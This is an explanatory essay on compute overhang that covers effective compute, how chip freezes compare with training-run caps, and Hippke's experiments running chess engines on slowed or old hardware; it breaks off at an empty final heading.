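# Compute overhang: how far AI could improve without better chips

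## What compute overhang means

Compute overhang is the unused potential for more capable AI on chips that already exist. "Compute" means computing power, and older texts say "hardware overhang" or "computing overhang". The overhang may exist because the software is inefficient and a better program would get more out of the same machines, or because a law or a company's own policy keeps developers from using the machines in full. The idea matters for forecasts of AI progress, and even more for plans to slow it down. Halting chip improvements or pausing very large training runs does not stop researchers from finding methods that need less compute, which developers can use straight away or when the pause ends.

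Chess is a small, clean example. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed a modern chess program to the pace of a 1994 desktop processor and found that it still played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. A desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before that loss if anyone had known how to program it.

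Writers on AI use the term loosely. Stein-Perlman (2023) asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, he advised people to avoid the term or define it every time. Defining it requires first explaining how developers build an AI system.

### Chips, algorithms and data

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Such a network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to improve the predictions. Chips do the arithmetic. Here, "algorithms" means the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting its numbers, and "data" means the text, code and other examples it learns from.

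Developers measure the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI company Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over three months on 30,000 chips, if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages 40% of that.

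Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and could run it on about eight. If that is roughly right, the cluster that trained GPT-4 could then have run about 1,250 copies at once. The gap grows with model size. By the commenter's arithmetic, a model three times as large takes about nine times the compute to train, because it also needs more text to learn from, but only about three times the compute to run.

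Training has two main stages. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes them in deliberately simplified terms in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge unsorted body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out what the model can do. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. In terms of perplexity, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

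Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Its main part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, although models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage. In figures from Kaplan's post reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904 and 0.902), but they score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. So a model can improve a great deal without better pretraining,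 though reinforcement learning also uses compute.

### Effective compute

Better methods and more chips both lead to better models, so researchers want a single scale for the two. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measure progress by holding performance constant and tracking how much the required compute falls. In English-to-French translation, for example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, surpassed a design from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. They suggest thinking of compute like money when prices change, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

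Effective compute puts this into a formula:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose a developer can do a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. Efficiency in that year is 1 by definition, so effective compute is also 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer triples its number of chips and keeps the old method, physical and effective compute both rise to 3 × 10²⁵. If it instead keeps the old chips and finds a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, physical compute stays at 10²⁵, but efficiency rises to 3, so effective compute is again 3 × 10²⁵. If it makes both changes, effective compute is 9 × 10²⁵.

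Extra chips and better methods are equivalent on this measure, but they differ in other ways. Extra chips cost money and use electricity, while a better method costs almost nothing to copy and works on every suitable chip that anyone already owns, so it can get around a limit on hardware. However, a saving measured in one setting may not carry over to another. AI Impacts notes that some improvements become available, or become the best choice, only at larger scales. These improvements have no single efficiency figure, because the gain depends on the size of the run and may disappear in a small one.

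*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the growth of effective compute in AI development at roughly tenfold a year. Its model assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. If "half" means half on a logarithmic scale, each factor has grown a little more than threefold a year. Because the even split is an assumption, the evidence for any particular rate of software progress needs to be examined separately.

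### Where software gains come from

Forethought counts every source of progress other than additional compute as software. This includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the tools developers build around a model, and techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers. These sources behave differently from one another when hardware is fixed.

A better algorithm reduces the number of operations needed for a given result, while better engineering performs the same operations faster. If engineers raise the chips in the earlier example from 40% of their top speed to 60%, the 10²⁶-operation run takes about 64 days instead of 96 and produces the same model. Hernandez and Brown separate these engineering gains from algorithmic efficiency because the dollar cost of training also depends on how fully the developer uses the hardware, which makes it a poor measure of algorithms alone. Engineering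 gains are also limited, since chips that already run at 40% of their top speed can get at most 2.5 times faster unless engineers also switch to less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster.

Better data lets a model learn more from each operation. Developers can filter out junk, choose more instructive text or write new examples without changing the network or the training procedure, and much of this work is mundane. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI companies have for years used AI models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. But good data can also depend on good models. AI Impacts observes that capable systems may generate useful data or attract users whose conversations become data, so a developer with weak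 models would have less to work with.

Under a legal limit on the FLOP in a training run, engineering that speeds up training only shortens the run, while better algorithms and data improve the model that the run can produce. For a developer who cannot get more chips, all three help.

### Three situations with one name

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out an early version of the idea in their 2010 conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. Several prominent computer scientists had argued that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within decades, and that human-level AI would follow soon after. Critics replied that having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg considered what would follow if the critics were right and AI was held back by poor software rather than by chips.

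Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that AI which arrives late would probably arrive abruptly. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. Few chips will be left over for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the missing piece is an idea instead, chips will keep improving for years after they could have run such an AI, and when the idea arrives, its discoverers can run a great many copies, or very fast ones, at once. Sandberg calls this spare computing capacity a "hardware overhang". Slower chip progress makes the overhang smaller in this case, since less spare hardware builds up while researchers search for the idea. He mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, as a possible precaution, but asks who would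 want to do that.

Salamon (2011) made the same point about software-limited AI. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry dating from October 2012 or earlier, describes a situation in which human-level AI needs only a small fraction of the easily available hardware. It cites *Intelligence Explosion*, a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then used the idea to ask how quickly a human-level system might become vastly superhuman. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, progress could be very easy at that point if one last insight arrives when much else is ready, or if a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

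Readers of the guide objected that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for bad software, we should expect developers to buy plenty of it long before their systems reach human level. For training, this has mostly proved true: developers of leading models begin, as Pachocki says, by building a large computer. The objection is weaker for running models, because whoever trains a model on thousands of chips can then run many copies on the same chips. Stein-Perlman objected instead to the claim that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so the claim is meaningless unless one specifies the methods.

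In policy debates since 2023, overhang has more often meant training runs that use less compute than the chips allow. AI Impacts defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more compute. They could do this without new discoveries. If a rule caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer could competently run 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

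Algorithmic overhang is the stock of better training methods that researchers have discovered but nobody has yet used in a large training run. A little always exists, because large runs take months and research continues during them. Delaying a large run adds to the stock. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continued its smaller-scale research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expected this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. The value of the untried methods is uncertain until someone uses them in a large run, because a method that helps in small runs may not work as well in a large one.

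### Stopping chips and stopping training runs

People often confuse two arguments about slowing AI that draw on these ideas. One concerns a chip freeze, in which chips stop improving while work on software continues. The other concerns a training pause, in which large training runs stop, or stop growing, while chips and software both advance.

The table shows how they differ if physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, close to Forethought's assumption, for three years. Its values are multiples of the starting level. "In use" is the effective compute behind the largest new model, and "held back" is the factor by which a developer could exceed it if the restriction ended.

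| Policy | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | In use | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 27 | 27 | 729 | 1 |
| Chip freeze | 1 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Cap on the FLOP of a run | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No new large models | 27 | 27 | 1 | 729 |

On this measure, models improve 27-fold through software alone during either a chip freeze or a FLOP cap. Under the cap, however, developers also accumulate 27 times the compute they may use in any one run, and lifting the cap would let them use it. A chip freeze leaves no such reserve, because developers adopt better methods as they appear and the better chips do not exist. The chip-freeze row assumes that the developer buys no more chips of the old design. If factories keep producing them, physical compute also grows, but more slowly and at greater cost.

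The reserve matters only if developers can use it. AI Impacts notes that a cap does no harm through overhang if it stays in force and nobody can evade it, and that easing a cap gradually differs from repealing it suddenly. In its two simple scenarios for a repeal, developers either jump to where they would have been without the cap or resume at the old pace from where they stopped. Its author expects something in between, partly because developers learn from a 10²⁷ FLOP run how to carry out a 10²⁸ FLOP run. The 27 and the 729 in the last column are therefore closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

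The 27 in every row of the algorithmic efficiency column is uncertain for a different reason. In Forethought's model, software progress depends on both the thinking that goes into new methods and the compute for experiments that test them. If experiments need ever more compute, a chip freeze would slow software progress too, and the figure for that scenario would be lower than 27.

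## What would continue if chips stopped improving

In 2012 the independent writer Gwern Branwen asked how a government might deliberately slow chip progress. Branwen's essay, *Slowing Moore's Law* (since revised), is mainly about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy of it as software. Many people who wrote about emulation thought the copies might be untrustworthy and dangerous, so Branwen wanted to know whether regulation could delay them.

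Branwen cites estimates that an emulation would need between 10¹⁸ operations a second, if simplified models of groups of neurons are good enough, and 10⁴³, if it has to follow single molecules. Reaching the higher figures would take many more decades of chip progress, which would require ever more advanced chip factories, or fabs, and few companies can build them. By Branwen's count, twenty manufacturers made chips of the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five made the 20- and 22-nanometre chips that were new in 2012. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning one for 2015 at more than $26 billion. A coalition of governments would therefore have only a handful of sites to regulate, and a fab is too large and uses too much power and water to hide.

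Regulation might push the industry into smaller, scattered fabs. Branwen argues that chips would then cost more and improve more slowly, as the regulator intended, because small fabs lose the economies of scale and the experience that come with volume.

Branwen concedes that AI designed from scratch might need far less hardware than an emulation if researchers find algorithms that evolution never hit on, though it might need just as much. Slower progress in chips therefore makes designed AI more likely to arrive before emulation, and may not delay designed AI much. Anthony Berglas had earlier proposed a more ambitious measure, a ban on making faster computers, to hold back every kind of AI. He argued that a small team can write software anywhere, but nobody can make advanced chips in a garage. He later stopped believing that a ban would work. Branwen does not claim that slowing chip progress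 would be wise, since it would make computing more expensive for poor countries and hold back economic growth, and thinks China would be unlikely to agree.

Today's AI is designed software, but it also needs enormous amounts of hardware, so a chip restriction would hinder it more than the contrast between emulation and designed AI suggests. The lowest estimate of the computing power needed for emulation, 10¹⁸ operations a second, is also now within reach. A thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would provide it, and AI developers use such chips by the hundred thousand. If that estimate is right, something other than hardware is holding emulation back, and a chip freeze would come too late to delay it.

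### Freezing designs, production or use

A government that wanted to freeze chips could stop companies from introducing better designs, stop them from making AI chips at all, or limit what developers do with the chips they have. In Branwen's account, chipmakers would find a few more savings in existing fabs and then stall if research ended, whereas research could continue after a halt in production, but its results would be available only in small, expensive batches.

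If chips stopped improving, the supply of AI computing power could still grow through higher spending. *AI scaling*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. Some of this growth comes from better chips and the rest from buyers spending more. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 leaves growth of about 1.7-fold a year from spending. If buyers kept increasing their budgets at that rate and chip designs stayed the same, each year's new chips would still add about 1.7 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

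The timing of a design freeze matters because chips improve in spurts. Performance per dollar hardly rose from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A freeze just after a new generation came out would have little effect at first. It would slow growth in the capacity to run AI agents more than growth in raw arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, and newer chips account for much of the difference.

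A production freeze is far harsher, since the stock of chips stops growing and then slowly wears out. Few would wear out at first, because AI chips last several years and sales have grown so fast that most of the computing power in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data comes from the last two years of shipments. The regulator could freeze production without closing fabs, because other parts of the supply chain are also bottlenecks. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit, limited output in late 2024, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited it through 2025.

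Individual developers could still get more compute under a production freeze by taking it from other users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 that add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the world's operating stock at that time at very roughly 16 million. The five could therefore have made a one-time gain of about 2.6-fold in their combined compute by outbidding everyone else, including the companies that use AI chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements.

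AI developers could also train models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Extending a 96-day run to nine months would allow 2.8 times as many operations on the same chips.

A cap on the size of training runs would let chip designs and software keep improving and chip production keep growing. Developers could use the additional chips for experiments and for serving customers, so this policy would slow algorithm research the least. A moratorium on building data centres falls between a production freeze and a cap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one for the United States in March 2026 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*,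 2026). If only one country banned new data centres, owners could still put newer chips into existing ones there or build abroad.

### When a production freeze ends

If chip research continued during a production freeze, the stock of unused designs might not lead to a burst of progress once the fabs reopened. Branwen offers suggestive evidence from hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit plants responsible for about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Until then, the price of storage had halved roughly every twelve months. Research continued elsewhere while the plants were under water, so prices should have dropped unusually fast after the repairs, but they did not. Even a return to the old pace from the higher post-flood price would have given about 79 gigabytes per dollar by August 2014, and Branwen found 33. The floods may not be the only cause, because the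 industry also merged down to three manufacturers in those years, which weakens competition.

Chips would probably be slow to recover too, because each step up in production takes longer to arrange than the one before. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands within about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, upgrading a fab takes about two, and building a leading fab from scratch takes four to five. A better training algorithm has no such delay, so a stock of unused algorithms is a more immediate concern than a stock of unused chip designs.

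The same authors expect growing lead times to slow the growth of compute even without a freeze, by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. They estimate that a trillion-dollar cluster, which current trends would produce around 2030, will arrive around 2035. So far the slowdown is hard to see. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the signs of slower growth in chip sales are not statistically significant.

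### Three years in numbers

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure and estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, though it says the evidence cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold.

With physical compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold over three years. If physical compute stopped growing and research continued at the same rate, effective compute would grow only 27-fold over the same period, all of it from software.

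The last column of the table covers the case where a shortage of chips slows research. "Half speed" means every gain takes twice as long to find, so three years of research produce what eighteen months used to.

| Efficiency growth per year | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute frozen | Compute frozen, research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 3,375 | 27 | 5.2 |
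| 6-fold | 27,000 | 216 | 15 |

These numbers may be easier to understand as delays. At the old pace of 15-fold a year, developers would have reached a 27-fold increase after about 15 months, so a three-year freeze sets them back 21 months. They end the freeze where they would have been after seven months if research runs at half speed, or after 19 months with sixfold efficiency growth and no slowdown in research. Progress continues in all three cases, but the freeze delays it by at least 17 months out of 36.

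The "Compute frozen" case in the table is stricter than a freeze on either chip designs or chip production. A design freeze removes only the 49% annual growth that comes from better chips. If the other drivers of the fivefold annual growth continued, training compute would still grow about 3.4-fold a year, and effective compute would rise about 1,000-fold over the three years. Under a production freeze, longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips could together give a developer about seven times as much training compute, which would raise the gain in effective compute from 27-fold to about 200-fold. This is an extreme case because it assumes the leading developers get every AI chip in the world and can train across all the buildings that house them.

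The fivefold figure may also be too high for the next three years. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because runs have become longer and leading developers have taken a larger share of the chips, and neither trend can continue indefinitely. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, effective compute without a freeze would rise 422-fold over the three years instead of 3,375-fold. Freezing compute would then reduce effective compute at the end of that period by a factor of 16 instead of 125.

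### Would scarcity make software improve faster?

The table assumes that efficiency grows at its old rate or more slowly. Some people expect it to speed up, because developers who cannot buy chips will put their money and their best researchers into using chips better. Developers would have a lot of money to redirect. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. People who hold this view often point to Chinese developers, who have worked under American export controls on chips.

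CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted such a shift in a report on what would happen when compute could no longer grow so fast. It expected researchers to turn to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and narrower applications, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which made a major advance without record amounts of compute. But it doubted that efficiency would fully make up for the lost growth. Bengio and colleagues also write that progress would depend more on algorithms if investment in compute fell. Algorithms would then account for a larger share of progress even if they improved no faster than before, because total progress would be smaller.

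The reply is that developers already pursue efficiency as hard as they can. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A method that halved the compute it needs for everything would be worth roughly another $50 billion to the company, with or without a freeze. Compute is not plentiful today either. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to an estimate in the Epoch AI newsletter. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, as one would expect if it was already searching hard for better methods.

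This reply seems right about how hard developers are trying, but less so about what they are trying to do. A developer that expects new chips in eighteen months has little reason to spend six months tuning its code for the old ones, and if its next training run will be five times larger, it will prefer methods that help at that size. If chips stopped improving, some neglected ways to save compute would become worth the effort. Tuning code can't make a chip run faster than its top speed, though, so those gains would be limited.

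Whether better software could make up for a freeze also depends on how much compute growth it has to replace. Efficiency would have to grow 15-fold a year to make up for a complete freeze in compute, far above the highest rate that Bengio and colleagues consider possible based on past data. For a design freeze, it would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which is within their range. Scarcity might therefore plausibly cancel much of the effect of a design freeze, but cancelling a long production freeze would require unprecedented growth in efficiency.

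Scarcity can also slow software progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI warns that slower growth in compute means fewer or smaller experiments and makes new algorithms harder to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to runaway software progress, but ultimately finds it unconvincing. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing under a design freeze, but under a production freeze, a developer that wanted more experiments would have to divert chips from serving customers or from its next large training run.

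### Getting more out of an existing model

Developers can also get better results from a finished model without retraining it. The efficiency rates in the table cover only training, so they exclude these gains.

Some gains require very few resources. According to Bengio and colleagues, language models became abruptly better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step. Programmers can also write a better harness, the software around a model that lets it open files, run code and read error messages. A harness may be only a few hundred lines long. Chip restrictions would not stop developers from writing one, though developers need some computing time to find out which version works best.

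Other gains come from running the model more times on each problem. Suppose a model solves a programming problem half the time, and a test reliably shows whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% with two attempts and 94% with four. If the model solves a harder problem one time in ten, ten attempts give a 65% chance. Without a reliable test, extra attempts help much less, because somebody still has to pick out the correct answer. They do not help at all on a problem the model can never solve.

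Letting a model make repeated attempts or reason for longer before it answers uses more chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for running models for users. Under a production freeze, a customer who wanted ten attempts at every problem would take up chips that could have served ten customers with one attempt each. Better instructions and harnesses don't need more chips, and they can free some up by helping the model get the right answer in fewer attempts.

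## Chess programs on old computers

Nobody has directly tested how far AI would improve in ten years without better chips. Chess is a partial substitute, because old programs still run, a fast computer can imitate a slow one, and playing strength is easy to measure. Chess players and chess programs (called engines) have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent should score about 64%, and a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2850.

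### Slowing Stockfish down

A chess engine looks ahead through positions that could arise from the current one, scores them, and picks the move that leads to the best result it can force. A faster processor examines more positions in the same time, so it usually finds better moves. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016, could examine in each game. If thinking time is fixed, examining a tenth as many positions corresponds to using a processor a tenth as fast.

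Stockfish 8 played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines, which tied its results to the usual rating scale. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert positions into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year a processor of that speed came out. Hippke estimated the error at about 20% for compute and up to two years for dates.

Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at the speed of a 2019 computer. Its rating dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 (70 MIPS). It needed up to two or three orders of magnitude less compute than the engines people used on the hardware of each period. Hippke equates this difference with slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

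Those ten years are the time between two computers, but a yearly rate of software progress has to be calculated from the time between two programs. By Hippke's later estimate, ordinary PC engines reached Kasparov's level on the hardware of the time in about 2006, ten years before Stockfish 8. A saving of 100- to 1,000-fold over ten years is a factor of 1.6 to 2 a year. That is slower than the roughly threefold annual gain that Bengio and colleagues estimate for language models.

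The saving looks far larger when measured against Deep Blue. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 480 purpose-built chips that examined 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion per move. Stockfish 8 needs only around 100,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, about 400,000 times fewer. But IBM was trying to win a match, and saving compute was a minor concern. Hsu, who designed the chips, thought that more software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent its time adding chess knowledge instead. PC engines are therefore a fairer baseline for what programmers in the 1990s could get out of a given amount of compute.

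It is also not certain that Stockfish on a 486 would have beaten Kasparov. The 2850 rating comes from games between engines, and people adapt to an opponent in ways a rating doesn't capture. In their first match, in 1996, Kasparov and Deep Blue were level after four games. Hsu recounts that Kasparov then worked out Deep Blue's weaknesses and easily won the last two.

### The 2021 rerun

Hippke repeated the experiment in July 2021 with a simpler method that others could reproduce, and described it in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time, then that copy played one with half its time, and so on through twelve halvings. The table shows every second halving, so each row has a quarter of the compute of the row above.

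| Positions examined per move | Elo | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 536 |

Cutting compute by three quarters lowers the rating by 34 points at the top of the table and by 536 at the bottom. A 386 from 1989 examines about 1,000 positions a second, or 22,500 in the 22.5 seconds the test allows per move. That would give Stockfish 8 a rating of roughly 2550, which is very strong for such a machine but far below Kasparov's. The first experiment had suggested that Stockfish's advantage over older engines shrinks on machines this slow, because they can't do much with any algorithm.

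The rerun changed the year in which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Hippke considers the new figure more realistic because it uses Stockfish's measured speed on real old PCs. MIPS overstates how fast old processors are at chess relative to modern ones. In benchmarks that Hippke posted under *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 150 MHz Pentium examined 20 positions a second for each MIPS, while a modern AMD processor examined 47.

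But 1997 may be too late an estimate. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that examined 6,200 positions a second. In 22.5 seconds it would examine about 140,000, enough for a rating above 2950. Hippke thinks rewriting the engine to suit an old processor might also make it a few times faster. Any date between 1994 and 1997 seems defensible, and any of them makes the overhang about a decade of hardware.

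### An old engine on a new computer

The rerun was a response to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had offered up to $10,000 for a careful version of the experiment. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano divides chess engine progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Running a new engine on an old computer measures the gain from better software. Giving an old engine enough compute to match a new one measures the gains from better software and better adaptation together, because programmers didn't design the old engine for so much compute.

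The two tests give nearly the same answer for engines released a few years apart. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Slowing the new version down to match the old gave a factor of about 30, though Hippke played only ten games to check this figure. Either figure implies that software improved about 1.5-fold a year.

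Good processors for under $1,000 became about eight times faster over the same eight years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The full gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate gains because they match the engine against its earlier versions. Hippke therefore credits software with 50–70% of the improvement. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research productivity, converts Stockfish's rating gains into equivalent compute and gets a similar pace, 55% a year.

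To compare engines about 25 years apart, Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games in the first attempt, which made the gap impossible to measure. On a rented server, it then drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which puts it about 941 rating points behind. Rebel's rating on a 90 MHz Pentium had been 1,215 points below Stockfish's on the new machine, so about 200 times more compute had gained it only 274 points. Hippke attributes 23% of the total gap to hardware and 77% to software.

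The split between hardware and software depends on which engine changes computers. Stockfish 8's rating fell by about 440 points when its compute was cut by a factor of 200. If Stockfish 13, the new engine, would lose about as much when moved to the old computer, hardware accounts for 36% of the gap by that measure and software for 64%.

The results of the two tests differ much more when measured in compute. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel on a modern computer while examining 800 times fewer positions, a saving of about 1.3-fold a year over 25 years of programming. To match Stockfish by running faster, Rebel would have to gain another 941 points. At 274 points for each 200-fold increase in speed, that would take another 70-million-fold increase, and probably far more, since returns diminish.

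The smaller figure is the better guide to a chip freeze, because methods that help only on faster computers would then be useless. It could still be somewhat too low. As Christiano notes, the first test understates progress if people have stopped working on the old task, and few programmers have spent the past 25 years optimizing chess programs for a 486.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which covers engines from 1957 to 2019, gives a very different split. It finds that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. Tenfold more compute is associated with 242 more Elo points. But computers and programs improved together, so a line fitted to the historical record attributes software gains to the compute that arrived at the same time. Hippke's experiments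 avoid this problem by holding either the computer or the program fixed. With the program fixed, tenfold more compute added about 70 Elo points to Stockfish 8 at the fast end of Hippke's 2021 test and about 840 at the slow end.

### Memory and neural networks

In the first experiment, the imaginary 486 had a gigabyte of memory. Its processor could have used that much, but almost no computer had it in 1994. Hippke estimated that this shortened the true overhang by less than a year. Engines use most of their memory to store positions they have already examined, and in the later tests the amount of memory made a difference of only a few points.

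Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores positions with a large neural network, reached about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium in Hippke's first experiment, but Stockfish 8 did as well with half the compute. Such engines can beat classical ones on modern hardware, so their advantage seems to depend on fast chips, especially graphics processors. A network may also not fit into an old machine's memory, though one commenter pointed out that a program can load it one layer at a time if the delay is acceptable. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks too, so Leela is probably a better analogy for them than Stockfish 8.

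Stockfish has used a small neural network since version 12, released in September 2020. On a fixed modern processor, the Computer Chess Index (2026) rates version 12 90 to 168 points above the previous version, which was less than eight months older, depending on the test conditions. The gain from version 8 to the version of January 2026 is 348 to 521 points. So software kept improving quickly on a fixed chip after Hippke's first experiment, but a 486 may be unable to use much of that improvement. A commenter on Christiano's post thought the network would need more memory than a 1997 PC had.

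The evidence from Go, a board game that was much harder for computers than chess, is more mixed. Another commenter on the same post reported that the neural-network engine KataGo plays at about 2300 Elo on a single ordinary processor core, even with almost no search. Older engines cannot reach that level even on large computing clusters. Running a trained network can evidently take little compute, but the commenter credits the advance mainly to new hardware that made training such networks practical.

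### Is chess typical?

Critics of the experiments doubted that chess reveals much about AI in general. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess is a biased example, chosen because programs improved steadily through many small tricks. On other problems, a single idea has cut the required compute by many orders of magnitude, or programmers found nearly the best method at the start. A commenter on Hippke's first post observed that adding two whole numbers never had an overhang.

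Christiano replied that machine learning also advances by slowly accumulating small tricks, and that since fields differ, it makes sense to measure more of them. That seems right, but the chess figures are then only one data point, and other kinds of software, such as logic solvers, have improved at quite different rates.

Chess history weakens the idea that an overhang must end in a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the best engine on a Swedish rating list each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years and coincided with a switch to faster test computers. Programmers gradually used up the spare capacity of old machines while those machines were going out of date.

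### The computers behind the engine

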